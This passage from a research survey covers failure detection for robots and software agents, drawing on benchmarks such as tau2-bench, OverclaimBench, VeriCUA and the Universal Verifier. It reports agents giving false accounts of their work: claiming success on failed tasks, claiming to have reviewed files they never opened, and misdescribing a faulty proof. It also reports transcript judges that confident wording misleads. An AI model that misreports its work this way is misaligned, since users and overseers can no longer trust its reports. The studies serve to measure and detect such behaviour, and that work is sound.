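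|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained checker helped a lot when there were many failures to catch, but in ordinary runs the results were slightly worse with it than with no checker. The six-run difference could be due to chance, although results were lower on all three tasks. Pacaud and colleagues attribute the lower results to the model's poor ability to distinguish success from failure. False rejects can do harm in such tasks, because a robot that tries again to stack a cup it has already stacked may knock the stack over.

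Guardian improved results in both conditions. In ten simulated tasks, it raised the average success rate from 45% to 54%. Guardian also checked plans before the robot moved, so some of this improvement may come from catching bad plans. The results show that a checker can be useful without being accurate everywhere, since it only needs to work on the robot that uses it.

### Missing evidence and lost evidence

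A model can score low because it failed to perceive an outcome, failed to track it, or never received the evidence, and the score alone doesn't show which. In the apple recording, the empty bowl was in view, so the model misread evidence it had. Other recordings don't show the outcome. One person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets for Chen's tests and marked 65 as too unclear to call a success or a failure. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on this set covers only the other 135. A robot at work would still have to decide what to do after an unclear step.

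Evidence can be missing because an object is hidden, the recording ends too early or the model sees too few frames. Ten frames spread evenly over a one-minute video are almost seven seconds apart. If a robot spills some water while carrying a glass, the spill may not appear in any of the frames.

Tracking is a different problem because the evidence was visible earlier but no longer is, as when a robot puts a candle in a basket and closes the lid. When RoboJev received only the final frame from each camera, its AUROC on the unseen laboratories fell from 0.890 to 0.776, so earlier frames matter for many verdicts. But these tests mostly concern single attempts, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can remember, after twenty more steps, that the candle went into the basket and nobody has taken it out.

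The cause of the assembly results is unclear. A fully inserted peg and one that stops just short may differ by only a few dozen pixels, and a careful person watching the same video might or might not see the difference. FailBench doesn't test this, because it compares detectors with the original labels, not with people who watched the same recordings. In some of its sources, such as RH20T, the person who assigned the labels had operated the robot and may have known things the video doesn't show.

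Force or sound recordings might show whether the robot succeeded in some of these cases. A peg that reaches the bottom of a hole meets sudden resistance, and a connector may click into place. Four of FailBench's sources include force or audio recordings, but the detectors used only images and the instruction, so the benefit remains unmeasured. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, note that developers can often get success and failure labels automatically from a robot's sensors or system logs. Where such a signal is reliable, a robot could use it directly instead of having a model infer the same fact from video. The robot could also pull gently on the peg and measure whether it moves.

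## What software agents report and what the records show

Software usually records what an agent did, so researchers can check the agent's report against the record. If the agent had to refund a customer, they can look for the refund in the database. If it had to read a file, they can check the log of its tool calls to see whether it opened the file. Robot tasks can be harder to check, because a person can watch a video of a robot inserting a peg and still be unsure whether the peg went all the way in.

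Researchers have measured two kinds of false report. A *false success* is a claim of completion that the environment's final state contradicts. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's action log shows it did not do. An agent that says it tested its code when it never did has overclaimed, even if the code works.

An agent that wrongly reports a task as done may never have looked at the result. It may have looked but misread what it saw, or lost track of it before writing the report. It may also have known the facts and misreported them. Forcing the agent to check would help only if it never looked, and improving its written record would help only if it lost track of what it saw.

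### Customer-service agents

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in tau2-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent can look up and change the company's records to handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A program then compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 of them.

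Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. "Has been processed" and "you're all set" count as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" count as admissions. A failed run with only claims is a false success, one with only admissions is an honest failure, and one with both or neither is ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
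|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

In total, 616 runs ended in false success, about 6% of all runs and about 10% of those in airline and retail. Treated as a check of its own work, the agent's last message had a false accept rate of about 36%.

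A human reader confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, so the phrases are a good guide to what the agents claimed. But the method uses only the wording and the overall result. If an agent refunded the wrong amount and truthfully reported that refund, the run would count as a false success, even though the agent had tracked the state of the database correctly and had only misunderstood the task.

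The share of failures that ended in false success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons in writing before it acts. According to Advani, in that reasoning before a false claim, it explained why the action should have worked instead of checking the state of the environment. Inferring success from the action in this way also fails when a candle slips out of a gripper.

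In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, and false success almost disappeared. A customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work may correct the agent before the conversation ends. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind, it had only 15 false successes, and it may differ from the other domains in further ways.

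### Agents that record their own status

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for things like email, payments, shopping and music. This analysis doesn't need to look for phrases, because an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Separate tests check whether the apps are in the right state. The runs are older than those from tau2-bench and used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder.

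Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, 2,602 times in all. Advani excluded them because their status carries no information about the result. The other two designs sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs where they left a status.

In Advani's counts, agents with these two designs wrote "success" about 2,000 times, and about 70% of those reports were false. All 454 of their "fail" reports were correct. As checkers of their own work, the agents never rejected a success but accepted three quarters of their failures, a balanced accuracy of about 62%.

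False success was most common on the easiest tasks, where it made up 88% of the failures with a status, and fell to 70% on the hardest. It was also typical of runs in which the agent mostly read data, such as by listing payments several times, and then declared the task complete. If a task requires a change and the agent has only read data, its list of calls is enough to show that the task isn't done.

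### Judges that read the transcript

A common way to catch false reports is to have a judge read the transcript. Advani gave five judges a set of tau2-bench transcripts that included about 95 false successes and 105 real ones, and measured how well their scores separated the two. The table gives the AUROC for several versions of the test.

| Judge | Whole transcript | Last message removed | Requests and tool results only | Whole transcript plus task specification |
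|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

No judge did much better than chance. Giving the judges a checklist or telling them to go through the transcript turn by turn did not help. In the last column, the task specification included the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could compare them with the agent's tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reached only 0.632, which suggests that the judges had enough information but did not use it.

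Advani argues that confident wording misled the judges. In a direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of failed runs to turn an honest admission of failure into a claim of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Wording therefore affects the verdicts, but three quarters of them stayed the same.

The judges were older models, so these results don't show what the best judges of late 2026 could do. Their general instructions also told them to output only a verdict, so the three that lacked built-in reasoning had little room to work through a long conversation.

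In Advani's comparison of false successes with honest failures on AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54. The agent had failed in both groups, so this figure does not measure whether judges can tell success from failure. A perfect judge of completion would therefore answer "not completed" for every run and score 0.50.

A simple classifier based mainly on counts of words and word pairs did better than the judges on tau2-bench, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms. But it recognises how failing conversations tend to read and doesn't work out what is in the database. Nearly all false successes came from airline and retail, while 44% of the real successes came from telecom, so a program that only recognised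 telecom conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full collection. When Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, in which an agent has to review a collection of files and write a short report, including an account of what the review covered. Reading files is much simpler than customer service, where an agent may fail because it misunderstood the company's rules, and the log of tool calls shows whether the agent read them. The five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release some payment software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next work period. The collections contain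 between 100 and 519 files, and each fits into the context window of every proprietary model tested. All the tools work, and no files are missing.

Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

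Smyth and colleagues used a lenient rule to decide whether an agent had covered a file. A file counted as covered if any tool call returned at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection. An agent whose text search returned one such line from a 300-line file would get credit for the whole file. Reads by subagents, helper agents that do part of the main agent's work, also counted. A review was incomplete only if at least one file was not covered under this rule.

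Even so, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage. In another 27.5%, the agent made no such claim but did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%. In the rest, the agent admitted that the review was incomplete.

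| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed full coverage | Of these: did not disclose the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% |
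| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |

Claude Fable 5 left the fewest reviews incomplete, but three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim and usually didn't mention the gap. A benchmark that counted only false statements would make Grok look honest, although its user would be about as poorly informed as one who was told something false.

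To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a billing program that stores full payment-card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results and 1.8% when it had not. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the extra misses, but it matters because it gives the user no reason to look again.

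In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring subagents rather than prohibiting them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation made agents more thorough without making the remaining gaps easier for a user to notice.

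The overall rates probably don't apply to everyday tasks. The researchers designed the collections to be demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. There were also only five tasks, so a different selection could change the averages considerably. There is stronger evidence that agents from every developer tested will sometimes claim, without any pressure to lie, to have read files they never opened.

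### False reports in ordinary use

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied the logs of 20,574 coding sessions by developers doing their own work. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The agent had misreported the status of its work in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600, which is about one for every six sessions.

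This count leaves out false reports that nobody challenged, such as when a developer believed the agent or fixed the code without comment. Across the sessions, which run from September 2024 to April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. Agents may have improved faster at writing code than at describing what they did, but developers may also have become better at spotting false reports.

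Model developers have also noticed the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, include a score for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found when the model was used for coding.

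In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. The agent's command to create the new folder didn't work, but the agent moved the files as if it had. When Gupta could not find them, he asked the agent to undo the move, and it searched for a folder that did not exist. Gupta concluded that the agent had never checked whether its command had created the folder.

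How the files disappeared is less certain. Gupta thought that Windows had renamed each file to the name of the missing folder, so that each one overwrote the last. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats this explanation. But Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows commands and had used AI for the analysis. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name. Another pointed out that if Gupta were right, the last file should have survived under the folder's name, but the agent's listing showed no such file. Whatever the cause, listing the new folder before moving anything would have revealed the problem.

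### Telling the causes apart

The Gemini CLI agent appears not to have checked whether its command to create the folder had worked. That explains the failure if the command returned nothing to suggest a problem. If it returned an error message, the agent had the evidence and misread or ignored it. The agent later said the command had "likely failed silently", but this doesn't settle the question because the agent was guessing after the files were gone.

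Advani's data reliably show that many claims were false, but they don't show what caused each false claim. In tau2-bench, a researcher could learn more by checking whether the agent looked up the record after its last change. If it didn't, it could only have inferred the result. If it did, and the lookup showed no refund, it either misread the result or misreported it. In the AppWorld runs where the agent had changed nothing, it could have known this without looking at the apps again, so a missing check doesn't explain the false claim. The agent may have lost track of its own calls, or it may have written "success" regardless.

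OverclaimBench establishes more, because its logs prove that the agent never looked at some of the files it claimed to have read. However, the false claim is about the agent's own reading, which its tool calls record. An agent working alone that claims to have read everything has therefore either lost track of which files it opened, failed to check its record, or misreported what it knew. An agent that uses subagents may instead have seen only their summaries and repeated a false claim without knowing it was false.

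Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This counts against simple forgetting as the main cause, because someone who loses count might overlook three missing files out of 200 but would rarely overlook 180. The result fits better with agents that write the expected kind of report without checking the record, or that know their review was incomplete and don't say so.

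Training may encourage overclaiming. If the people or programs that rate a model's work see only the final report, a convincing claim of completeness can score as well as completed work, and an honest admission that the work is incomplete may score lower. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims by its earlier model o3 and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the overclaims they measured.

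They also describe a clear case of an agent misreporting what it had read. They gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. That step was also the only one without a justification, but the model reported that every step was justified. It seems to have described the proof it expected to find. Reading more would not have helped, because the whole file was already in its context.

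The coding sessions are the weakest evidence about causes. The logs contain what the developer and the agent wrote and did, but in many objections the developer says only that something doesn't work. Tang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign causes to the episodes. Its labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 65% of the time.

None of these studies can show directly that an agent had the right facts when it wrote a false report, because the logs record what information reached the model but not how the model interpreted it.

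### Long tasks with checkable results

Agents that often misreport their failures can still succeed at very long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a March 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report continued rapid progress in METR's November update.

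An agent could hardly do this if it regularly lost track of its work. If a 12-hour task consists of 12 independent one-hour parts, an agent that completes half of such tasks has to get each part right, or correct it in time, about 94.4% of the time (0.944¹² ≈ 0.50). A coding agent can reopen a file, run the program or repeat a test whenever it needs to know where things stand. These checks can replace much of the tracking, so the model may not carry the whole state of the project in its activations.

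The number of hours is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR's test had few very long tasks at the time and that human completion times for these were often estimates. METR has since added longer tasks.

Models do worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In such work an agent cannot run a program to check whether a step succeeded, so it has to rely on its own judgment.

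The time horizon also doesn't measure what agents report when they fail. Two models could both complete half of the 12-hour tasks, while one reports its failures and the other reports success every time. They would have the same time horizon, but a user of the second model would have to check every result to find the half that is wrong.

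## Written state records and checkers that inspect the environment

Researchers can test whether an agent lacks evidence or loses track of it by supplying what might be missing. If the agent does better when it keeps a written record built from the same information, poor tracking was part of the problem. If a checker does better when it can open files or query a database, it had lacked evidence it needed. These additions often change other things too, such as the examples in the prompt, so the most informative comparisons remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged.

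### Keeping a written record

*Statler* (Yoneda, Fang et al., 2023) divides the work of directing a robot arm between two prompted language models. The *reader* receives the user's request and a written record of the objects, and writes code for the robot. The *writer* receives the old record and a description of the action, and produces a new record, which the system stores for the next request.

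In one task, a clean block becomes dirty when it touches a dirty one, and the robot can't see dirt. Suppose the record lists a dirty cyan block and a clean yellow one, and the user asks the robot to put the cyan block on the yellow one. The reader generates the command that moves the block. The writer then records the cyan block's new position and marks the yellow block as dirty. If the user later asks for all the clean blocks, the reader can leave out the yellow one without working through the earlier requests again.

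Yoneda and colleagues ran 20 episodes of 5 to 16 requests for each of three simulated tasks. With the record, the system completed 50% of the episodes about moving blocks, 40% of those about dirty blocks and 55% of those about comparing weights. A version that worked from the list of past actions instead completed none. Both versions handled at least 98% of the requests that did not depend on earlier events. On requests that did, the record raised accuracy from 31% to 83%, from 5% to 65% and from 0% to 55% on the three tasks, respectively. Poor state tracking limited these early models, and writing states down helped, as theory predicts for transformers.

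However, the writer updates the record from the request, not from the result. Like SayCan, Statler therefore assumes that every action worked.

*StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) had a single model keep the record. Before each action, GPT-3.5 wrote down the goal, its location, what it was holding and a short thought. These lines stayed in the context, so the model could read them with the environment's latest response before the next action. The model completed 77% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, but only 64% without the lines for location and held objects. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing those lines raised success from 17% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the WebShop difference could be due to chance. WebShop tasks also took fewer than 10 steps on average, compared with 20 to 30 in ALFWorld, so there was less to track.

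Formatting affected success at least as much as the state record did. ALFWorld accepts "put apple in/on fridge" but rejects "put apple in fridge". When Rozanov and Rei corrected such commands automatically, success rose from 50% to 77%. Writing the state in JSON, a structured data format, lowered success from 77% to 59%. So a gain of a few points after adding a record is weak evidence that poor state tracking caused the earlier failures.

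### Comparing the desired state with the actual one

Statler and StateAct record what is true but leave the model to decide whether a subgoal is complete. *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes that decision a separate step. For the subgoal "heat the mug", a language model writes the conditions that should hold, such as that the mug is hot. The system also keeps a record of the actual state and updates it after every action. A small trained classifier then compares each condition with the record and labels the condition supported, unresolved or contradicted. In this example, the condition is unresolved if the record has no temperature for the mug and contradicted if the record lists the mug as cooled.

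The agent moves to the next subgoal only when every condition is supported. A contradiction or a rejected action triggers a prompt to correct the mistake. Otherwise, the agent keeps working on the current subgoal.

With the small model Qwen3-14B, ProLoop completed 96.5% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 83.6% for ReAct, the best of four other methods. With GPT-5.6 the margin was narrower, at 97.5% against 92.5% for a method that revises its plan after feedback. Zou and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using Qwen3-14B:

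| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.5% |
| A language model compares the same written states | 86.6% |
| No written states, and the model judges progress from the history | 85.1% |

The written states added only 1.5 points when a language model compared them. Most of the gain came from the trained classifier, so this model's main difficulty was judging whether the record satisfied the subgoal. Without the comparison step, the agent moved on from 16% of subgoals before completing them, while the full system never did.

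Two features of the experiment favoured ProLoop. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on ALFWorld's training tasks, and a conventional program filled in the actual state from the game's text messages. On a real robot, a vision-language model has to do this from camera images. Their robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, but they tested no other method on it, so these trials don't show how much the comparison helped.

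### Plans written as states

*World State Generator* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the plan is a list of states to reach. For an invoice, the list might include "the invoice has been located" and "the invoice has been submitted for payment". The agent acts until it can report on the first state, and another model checks whether that state holds. If it does, the agent moves to the next state; otherwise, the planner receives the failed state and the checker's findings. For example, if the company's software rejects the submission because the invoice is still a draft, the planner can insert "the invoice has been approved" before the submission.

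Jeong and colleagues trained two models of about 30 billion parameters on 238,563 such repairs. The repairs came from simulated worlds in which a program enforced the rules and decided whether the agent had reached the goal. The trained planners outperformed the same models using only prompts on all seven benchmarks, by 3.4 to 31.9 points. The largest gain was on PlanBench-XL, a test of planning with many software tools, where Qwen3.6-27B went from 16.1% to 48.0%.

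Both versions checked every state, so these gains measure how the planner responds to a failed check, not the value of checking. An agent can receive a correct verdict and still respond with a useless repair. On a benchmark of simulated websites, 38% of the untrained Gemma model's repairs just reworded the failed state, compared with 19% after training.

### Checkers that look for themselves

The systems described so far check steps while the agent is working. Other checkers examine a finished task, and some can gather more evidence themselves. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these don't show whether the task was completed, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then runs commands or operates the programs itself.

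Cui and colleagues argue that checking a task is often easier than doing it. Buying a book online takes many steps, but confirming the purchase may only require opening the order page. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks in a version of the OSWorld benchmark and, as a checker, gave the right verdict 83.1% of the time. These figures exaggerate how much easier checking is, because a checker can be right half the time by guessing, while an agent that acts at random will complete almost no tasks.

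*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that explores the application before deciding what to test. It looks through the installed programs, folders and databases, then lists requirements that follow from the instruction. For each requirement, it chooses checks, such as reading a file or taking a new screenshot.

In VeriCUA, the software around the model rejects any finding that doesn't cite a check that ran. VeriCUA can use the agent's claim of completion to decide where to look, but never as proof. This guards against the confident wording that misled simple judges of customer-service transcripts. One piece of lasting evidence, such as a stored file, is enough to confirm a requirement, but two separate checks must agree to reject it. VeriCUA passes a run if every mandatory requirement holds, fails it if any does not, and abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

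In one test, an agent had to record a single video on a phone and reported success. VeriCUA found three new clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run. A judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted it, as did a script that a model had written for the task. The table gives the false accept rates of all three checkers, which all used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Screenshot judge | Model-written script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
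|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The screenshot judge is a weak baseline because it had to answer in one word from one image. The AndroidWorld comparison is also small, with VeriCUA wrongly accepting about three runs and the judge six.

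A comparison between two versions of VeriCUA is better evidence that observation was the bottleneck. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues tested one version that could see only the screen and another that could also read files and databases. The extra access raised the share of runs VeriCUA decided from 45% to 82%, and the share of successful runs it accepted from 58% to 88%. Each version wrongly accepted three of the 41 failed runs.

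Without access to the machine, VeriCUA's procedure helped much less. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest recordings, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 65% for the single call.

### How abstentions affect the comparison

Sun and colleagues count every abstention as a rejection. This automatically lowers the false accept rate, and a checker that abstained on every run would have a rate of zero.

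Their OSWorld figures allow a rough correction for abstentions. The agent failed about 201 of the 361 tasks according to the benchmark. VeriCUA abstained on about 37 of those failures and accepted 28 of the other 164, a false accept rate of 17%. If it had guessed at random on the 37, its rate over all 201 failures would have been about 23%. Both rates are below the judge's 27.9%, although the runs that VeriCUA decided were probably easier than the rest.

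Treating abstentions as rejections also meant that VeriCUA accepted fewer of the successful OSWorld runs than the judge did (71% versus 75%). VeriCUA abstained on nearly all the successes it missed, so a person who reviewed the undecided runs could recover most of them.

### A careful reader of recordings

A checker can also improve by making better use of the evidence in a recording. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the Universal Verifier, which judges web tasks from the agent's actions and screenshots without accessing the website. It writes its criteria from the task alone, because an earlier version that wrote and scored them together tended to choose criteria that the agent had met. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so that it doesn't overlook a decisive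 screenshot from the middle of a long run.

The verifier also judges separately how well the agent worked and whether the user got what they asked for. If a website requires a login that the agent doesn't have, the agent may have done everything right, but the task isn't done. Step verification depends on the second judgment.

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

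κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 80% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The table gives results for 106 web tasks that outside annotators labelled. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier judges.

| Checker and model | False accept rate | False reject rate | Balanced accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 64% | 0.13 |
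| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 77% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 74% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 81% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted failed runs, but it rejected almost a third of successful ones. When both use the same model, it beats WebVoyager modestly in balanced accuracy and by much more in κ, partly because only about one run in six succeeded, which favors a strict verifier. On another 140 tasks its false accept rate was 1%, but the researchers had used those tasks while developing it.

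They conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, since the κ between annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. But annotators judged each run both before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and the conclusion depends on which judgments are used. The verifier's κ was only 0.39 with the first judgments and 0.63 with the later ones.

### Errors in the reference answers

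Some of that rise came from annotators correcting real mistakes. They changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It applied the right filters and an annotator accepted its answer, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same search results. Annotators may also have deferred to a detailed explanation in less clear cases, so the changes don't prove that the verifier was always right.

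In a separate review, an expert rejected 8 of 30 runs that annotators for another benchmark, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful. People, like many models, seem to mistakenly accept a run because the agent's method looked sensible.

Scripted tests also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false accepts on OSWorld were correct runs that the benchmark's script had marked as failures. If they are right, the scripts rejected at least 18 of about 178 correct runs, or 10%, and VeriCUA's real false accept rate was between 5% and 6%. The screenshot judge's rate might fall too, since it may have accepted some of the same runs.

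In an audit of 814 recorded runs, VeriCUA's verdict differed from the benchmark's label in 81. A model from a different family, which was shown neither verdict, matched VeriCUA in 51 of these cases and the benchmark in 20, and was unsure about 10. Cui and colleagues note that scripts have trouble with open-ended tasks and tasks with several valid solutions. For example, a script that checks for one file name will reject a correct document saved under another.

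### What a program can and cannot check

A program can check some subgoals exactly. Suppose the subgoal is "the Acme Consulting invoice, and no other, has been submitted for payment". The company's database stores a status for each invoice, and both invoices below start as "approved".

| What the agent did | Acme invoice afterwards | Other invoice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted the Acme invoice | submitted | approved |
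| Tried to submit it, but the software refused | approved | approved |
| Submitted both invoices | submitted | submitted |

A test that reads only the Acme row correctly rejects the second run but wrongly accepts the third. If the test also requires that no other row has changed, it judges all three runs correctly. The agent's report can't affect the result. The test is exact about the database, but it doesn't show that Acme received the money.

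In a task from *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a woman wants to move a family dinner and asks an agent to email her husband. A program can confirm that the agent sent one reply in the right email thread, but no fixed rule can decide whether the reply makes the intended request. "Could we eat at eight instead?" and "Eight would suit me better tonight" both make it, while "Are we still eating at eight?" does not, even though it uses almost the same words as the first. Yang and colleagues use language models to judge whether the reply makes the request, and the models' majority verdicts agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of audited cases.

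Other conditions are clearly defined but can't be observed. Statler's robot, for example, has no sensor for dirt. If nobody has specified whether a block was clean at the start, no program can determine this, and the correct entry in the record is "unknown".

### When the model writes the wrong state or test

In all these systems, a language model still writes the record, the desired state or the test, and it can make mistakes. Statler's state-writing model sometimes made up whether a block was clean when the input didn't specify it. In StateAct, the written state matched that of a rule-based tracker 88% of the time, so about one entry in eight was wrong.

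Models also write bad tests. The script writer in Sun and colleagues' experiments did not inspect the application first, and its scripts sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. Early versions of the Universal Verifier added requirements that the user had not asked for. When the task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify, the criteria also required ticket information and links.

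A checker can misjudge even a well-written state. Jeong and colleagues reviewed failed runs from two benchmarks by hand. In 20% of them, the checker rejected a state that already held, which set off an unnecessary repair. In another 45%, the plan's state was correct but the agent failed to reach it. Since they reviewed only failed runs, the 20% is not a false reject rate.

The later systems reduce these errors by giving the model less to write. In ProLoop's text-based tests, a program fills in the actual state, and in VeriCUA, fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. These measures make invented evidence less likely, but they can't add a requirement the model left out. In the video example, VeriCUA caught the error because it interpreted "one video" as exactly one. If it had only required that a new video exist, the three clips would have passed, even though the evidence for every finding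 was sound.

A model that checks its own work may be especially likely to miss its own omissions. In Sun and colleagues' tests on live systems, Gemini 3 Flash both performed the tasks and checked them, so a misreading of the instruction could affect both the work and the check. Using the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker raised VeriCUA's accuracy on AndroidWorld only from 90.5% to 91.9%, a difference of about one run.

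## Whether outputs alone can show that a model tracks state

Comparing a checker's verdicts with the true outcomes shows how often it was right in the cases tested. Developers usually want to know more, such as whether it will be right in other cases (its reliability) or whether it reaches its verdicts by keeping track of the world (its method). A company can establish that a checker is reliable enough for its invoices without knowing the method. But nobody can test every case, and two methods that agree on all the tested cases may disagree on the next one.

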